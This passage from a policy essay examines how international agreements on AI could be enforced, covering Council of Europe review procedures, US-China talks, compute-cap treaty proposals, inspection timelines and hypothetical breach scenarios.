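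The committee should also publish a grade for each recommendation, with separate totals for those fully, partly and not carried out. GRECO's results for the United Kingdom and Romania show why this is needed. The committee should mark which recommendations are urgent, so that a government cannot raise its score by completing only the easy ones. It should be able to publish without the government's consent, which was required in the case of Belarus. But there is only limited evidence, such as Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game, that grades themselves change behaviour.

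Finally, the convention has no fund to pay for permanent staff, but the Conference could arrange for parties to lend each other engineers and share test results. A government that admits early that it cannot assess its systems should receive this help before its performance is graded, much as countries could refer themselves to the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee.

### One overdue state

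Suppose the Conference adopts these rules, and a small country that joined in April 2027 misses its first deadline on 1 April 2029. In May the committee asks why. The government replies that no ministry is responsible for the report, and it accepts an offer of two engineers. The engineers help agencies list 40 AI systems, including software that flags families for possible child benefit fraud. The government still does not send a report, so the committee invites a minister to a hearing in October.

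The minister does not come, and the committee starts its review anyway. It has the list of systems, a court judgment, and files from a lawyers' association on 30 families whose payments stopped after the software flagged them. The national oversight body confirms that nobody assessed the software before the agency started using it. The committee gives the government four weeks to correct any factual errors.

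In January 2030 the committee publishes its report. It finds that the government has no working procedure for assessing risks, and gives the government six months to assess the benefit software and tell the families how to appeal. The lawyers' association uses the report in court, and an opposition party forces a debate in parliament. The minister orders the assessment. In July the committee reads the assessment and asks the association whether the families have received their letters. Some families have their money back 15 months after the missed deadline, whereas GRECO took seven years to reach its public declaration on Belarus.

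This depends on people inside the country using the report. If the courts were weak and the newspapers ignored it, the minister could ignore it too. The committee could ask for a visit and then declare publicly that the country had not complied, but it could not fine the government, and the Conference could not suspend the country for failing to report. The convention lets the Conference restrict a party's participation only after the Council of Europe has expelled that party or broken off relations with it over serious violations of the Council's basic principles. A government tired of the criticism could also leave the convention. If it gave notice on 10 August 2030, it would be out on 1 December.

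The government might instead move the software to its security service and claim that it now protects national security. The committee could ask what had changed and point out that policing child benefit fraud is ordinary law enforcement, but it could not demand to see the system. If a company in the same country were training a dangerous model, the committee would have even less basis for questioning the government. Governments must exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate", and most of the convention's other duties would not apply until the company made the model available.

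## Follow-up for limits on AI development

A treaty could go further than the Council of Europe's convention and bar developers from training a dangerous model. It might cap the compute used for any one model, or require developers to stop training a model once it showed a dangerous ability. A government that secretly broke either limit could gain a lasting lead.

### What the United States and China have agreed

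In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text refers to an AI dialogue. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

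The US-China dialogue does not limit what either country may develop. It covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi sounded more open to a treaty, but safety coordination need not include limits on development.

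The two leaders did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen reported that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Public statements about the incident channel also did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Each government would choose what to report, so the channel might reveal an accident but not a secret training run.

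### Three proposals

The most detailed plan for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Smaller runs using more than a hundredth of that amount would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

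The cap is so low that it would forbid work companies have already done. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much compute as the cap allows. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, because the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which development would continue until a model was found to be too dangerous. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, used only to decide which models need examination, and would test those models during training. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that development paused. Earlier proposals that the paper reviews put the first compute threshold anywhere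 from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the choice of limit open and focus on inspection. They want a new international body to run a permanent monitoring network, and they want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically.

| | Draft superintelligence agreement | Conditional treaty | Automatic triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects a breach | Inspectors, whistleblowers and national intelligence services | Safety institutes, auditors and cloud companies | A monitoring network and inspectors |
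| Who decides | The United States and China, unanimously | Safety institutes | A preset trigger starts the inspection |
| How fast | Five days for an explanation, no deadline for a ruling | No deadlines | Inspection without waiting for an accusation |
| What follows | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | Governments pause the model | Left open |

### Who detects a breach and who decides

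Under the draft superintelligence agreement, each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would interview researchers, since banned research leaves few physical traces. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers.

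An executive council would rule on suspected breaches. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree. Neither could therefore be found in breach without its own consent, and either could block an inspection of a suspected site. Scher and colleagues accept this because no limit would work without both countries. As a partial remedy, they would have the treaty's technical staff pass all their information to both governments, each of which would also investigate on its own. The United States would then still have the evidence if China vetoed an official finding against itself.

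Scholefield and colleagues would have experts decide instead. But a safety institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so each government would have to trust the other's institute. China had no official national institute when they wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that shared the role.

Test results can also be ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A government told to halt its leading company's work would therefore have strong grounds to dispute the result. Righetti suggests tests that would settle the question, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could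 make a bioweapon with the model's help. A compute cap avoids this dispute because inspectors only have to measure the size of a training run, but size is a poorer guide to danger than test results.

Automatic triggers address the earlier problem that governments rarely accuse a country with a powerful protector. The monitoring network would combine data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing with readings that operators volunteered. But unusual readings often have innocent causes. If the network checked 400 data centres in one country every month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce 48 false alarms a year. The draft superintelligence agreement allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If staff first asked for an explanation and records settled three-quarters of the alarms, 12 would still need a visit.

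A new inspectorate would also have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### How fast the follow-up has to be

Scher and colleagues wanted a procedure fast enough that countries would wait for a ruling before acting alone. A government would have 36 hours to acknowledge another government's concern and five days to explain itself. Once the council approved an inspection, inspectors would get access within 24 hours. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's approval or its final ruling, so two governments that disagreed could leave a case open indefinitely.

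The time available depends on the number of hidden chips and the cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table extends this calculation to larger sites and to 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs.

| Hidden chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
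|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. The larger site could break the lower cap before its government had to acknowledge a question. The resulting model would probably not be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect danger. The same site would need almost four months to train a model a hundred times larger. A low cap therefore gives reviewers more time, but it also requires governments to give up more.

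### Closer monitoring

The mildest response to a breach is to watch the country more closely. Inspectors could stay at a site, or the government might have to update its chip register every week. Closer monitoring suits a country that kept poor records, because it fixes the problem and costs little.

Governments will object that inspectors could learn commercial and military secrets. The draft superintelligence agreement tries to limit this risk by letting the inspected country approve the inspectors and requiring inspectors to pass on only relevant information. The treaty's staff would keep lists of approved inspectors so that a country could not use its right of approval to delay a visit.

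Closer monitoring does little about a breach that has already succeeded, because a country that has finished training a banned model can accept permanent inspectors and keep the model. Such monitoring would mainly deter a government that planned to cheat repeatedly.

### Losing access to chips and technology

The draft superintelligence agreement also lets the council order a country to give up AI hardware, and denies large groups of chips to countries outside the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared technology the most promising incentives. They describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify countries' compliance with AI standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

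These measures would put the most pressure on countries that import their chips. They would also depend on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could probably not join because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear safeguards, where Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Trade pressure is weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Other countries could hardly cut the United States off from chips that its own companies design, unless Taiwan joined in. China has more to lose, but the United States already restricts which chips it can buy. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say that new American curbs on AI chips could test the two countries' improved relations. China cannot lose access to chips it is already barred from buying, so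 the United States would first have to offer it more chips under the treaty, then stop supplying them if China cheated.

American officials would object that the chips could help China catch up. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring that the chips go only to monitored sites. The draft superintelligence agreement would normally let members sell chips to one another if the treaty's staff tracked the chips. Even so, the offer would conflict with Trump's wish to preserve American leadership.

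Scher and colleagues mention a more direct method that they left out of their draft. New chips could contain locks that needed regular approval from several countries, and a country's chips would shut down if it broke the treaty. But this would give each power a way to disable its rival's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. Locks that blocked only large training runs would be safer, if engineers could make them reliable.

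### Releasing the other parties from their limits

If either the United States or China cheated, the other might also respond by abandoning its own limits. This threat deterred cheating in the racing calculation, and neither country could veto it.

Dropping the limits after another country breaks them is the response most likely to bring about what the treaty was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues do not include it in their draft, which would require a country that wanted to leave to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of chips. They expect a race to end in disaster for everyone, so they would rather stop the cheater than let others join in. A government could also use a doubtful accusation as an excuse to drop limits it disliked.

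A partial release from the treaty would be less dangerous than a full one. If inspectors found that one country had trained a model with three times the permitted compute, the other country could train one model of the same size and then return to the cap. The first country would lose much of its advantage, and the rest of the treaty would survive. This would be reasonable if the cap were well below the level at which models become dangerous, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, but a second model would make matters worse if the first was a threat to everyone.

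### Sabotage and force

The draft superintelligence agreement goes further than any other treaty examined here. If a country had credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The country would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards.

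The obvious danger is escalation, since a nuclear-armed government is unlikely to accept an attack on its territory just because it once signed a treaty allowing such attacks. The review also offers little protection, because an attacker with a seat on the council could veto a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues reply that countries will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules would strengthen deterrence and make misuse harder. Clear rules might help against a small country with a secret project, but they would do much less to make threats between the United States and China believable.

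Using force would also make review harder. In Iran, bombing left inspectors unable to verify where the enriched uranium was. A government that expected an inspection report to lead to an air strike would have good reason to keep inspectors out, as Iraq's government had. A review body should therefore have no role in authorising force, although it cannot stop governments from using its reports to decide whether to attack.

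### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Follow-up would matter less if AI agents themselves complied with treaties. Developers already use agents to write code and run experiments, and could train them to refuse banned tasks, such as setting up a training run above the cap.

Restricting agents this way might stop a careless manager, or a company hiding its work from its own government. A determined government could use an agent without the restriction, or have engineers do the job by hand. It could also split the run into parts so that no single agent saw its full size. Inspectors would still have to find out which agents a laboratory was using and what its chips were doing.

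### A graduated procedure

A workable treaty could combine the deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft with automatic triggers. In the procedure below, a technical office employed by the treaty's members handles the early steps, and no member can veto those steps.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The office asks the government in confidence about an unusual reading | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to explain |
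| Help | Engineers help the operator to rebuild its records and register its chips | Ten days |
| Visit | Inspectors enter if the explanation is missing or does not fit the evidence | 24 hours' notice |
| Finding | The office publishes one of three results: explained, unexplained or breach | Five days after a visit, two after a refusal |
| Closer monitoring | The site runs only work that inspectors can check | From the finding until the office is satisfied |
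| Loss of benefits | Members stop supplying chips and shared technology | At once after a breach, until the country complies |

Refusing a visit would itself be a breach, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Otherwise a government could avoid the later steps by refusing visits.

When the office sends its first question, it should also ask the operator to stop any large training run. Nobody could check whether the run had stopped until inspectors arrived, but a government that let it continue could no longer blame poor records. Scher and colleagues' draft already lets technical staff pause a declared run that looks dangerous.

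The loss of benefits would take effect unless every member except the accused country voted against it. This rule, similar to the one the WTO uses for its rulings, would prevent a single ally from protecting a cheater. The United States and China might refuse to join without a veto. They would give up less than it seems, because the final penalty is lost trade and technology, and either could still leave. Trump's opposition to global rules suggests that the present American government would not accept even this.

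The first four steps alone would be non-punitive review, but here a state found in breach also loses a conditional benefit.

### An unexplained data centre

Suppose the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. On 5 March 2029, the monitoring network finds a site that is not on the register of its host country, which imports its chips. The site is drawing 30 megawatts, enough for about 20,000 H100s, and older satellite images show that its cooling equipment has been running since 20 January. If every chip had worked on one model since then, the run would already be at 75 per cent of the limit and would pass it on 19 March.

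The office sends its question that day, and the government acknowledges it on 6 March. On 10 March the government explains that a company rents the chips to hospitals and film studios, and that nobody told it to register. The company's bills account for only half of the computing time. Two engineers arrive on 12 March and collect the missing records from the company's customers. By 20 March they have accounted for all but 2 per cent of the computing time, and the remainder is far too little for a banned run. The office publishes its result on 22 March, and the government registers the site.

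Non-punitive review was enough in this case because the government wanted to comply and needed help to prove it. Without the review, a rival that saw the same satellite images might have assumed the government had a secret project and begun one of its own.

Now suppose the government gives the same explanation on 10 March but sends no records and turns down the engineers. The office announces a visit on 11 March, and guards turn the inspectors away the next day. On 14 March the office publishes a finding of breach, and other members stop delivering chips. The government had expected to import 100,000 chips that year, five times as many as the site holds, so it has a strong reason to give in. If it lets the inspectors in on 18 March, they can stop the run a day before it reaches the cap.

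If the government waits until April, the model may be finished. Inspectors could watch the developer delete it but could not be sure nobody had kept a copy. Restoring the chip deliveries might then reward the government for ending a breach that had already given it what it wanted.

The same events would end differently in a leading AI power that could make its own chips. Losing deliveries would do it little harm, so it might let the run continue. By 14 March its rival would know that the site was large enough for a banned model, that nobody had accounted for its work, and that the government had refused entry. The rival would have to decide whether to keep to its own limit without knowing what the chips were training, and the office could only ask again to visit.
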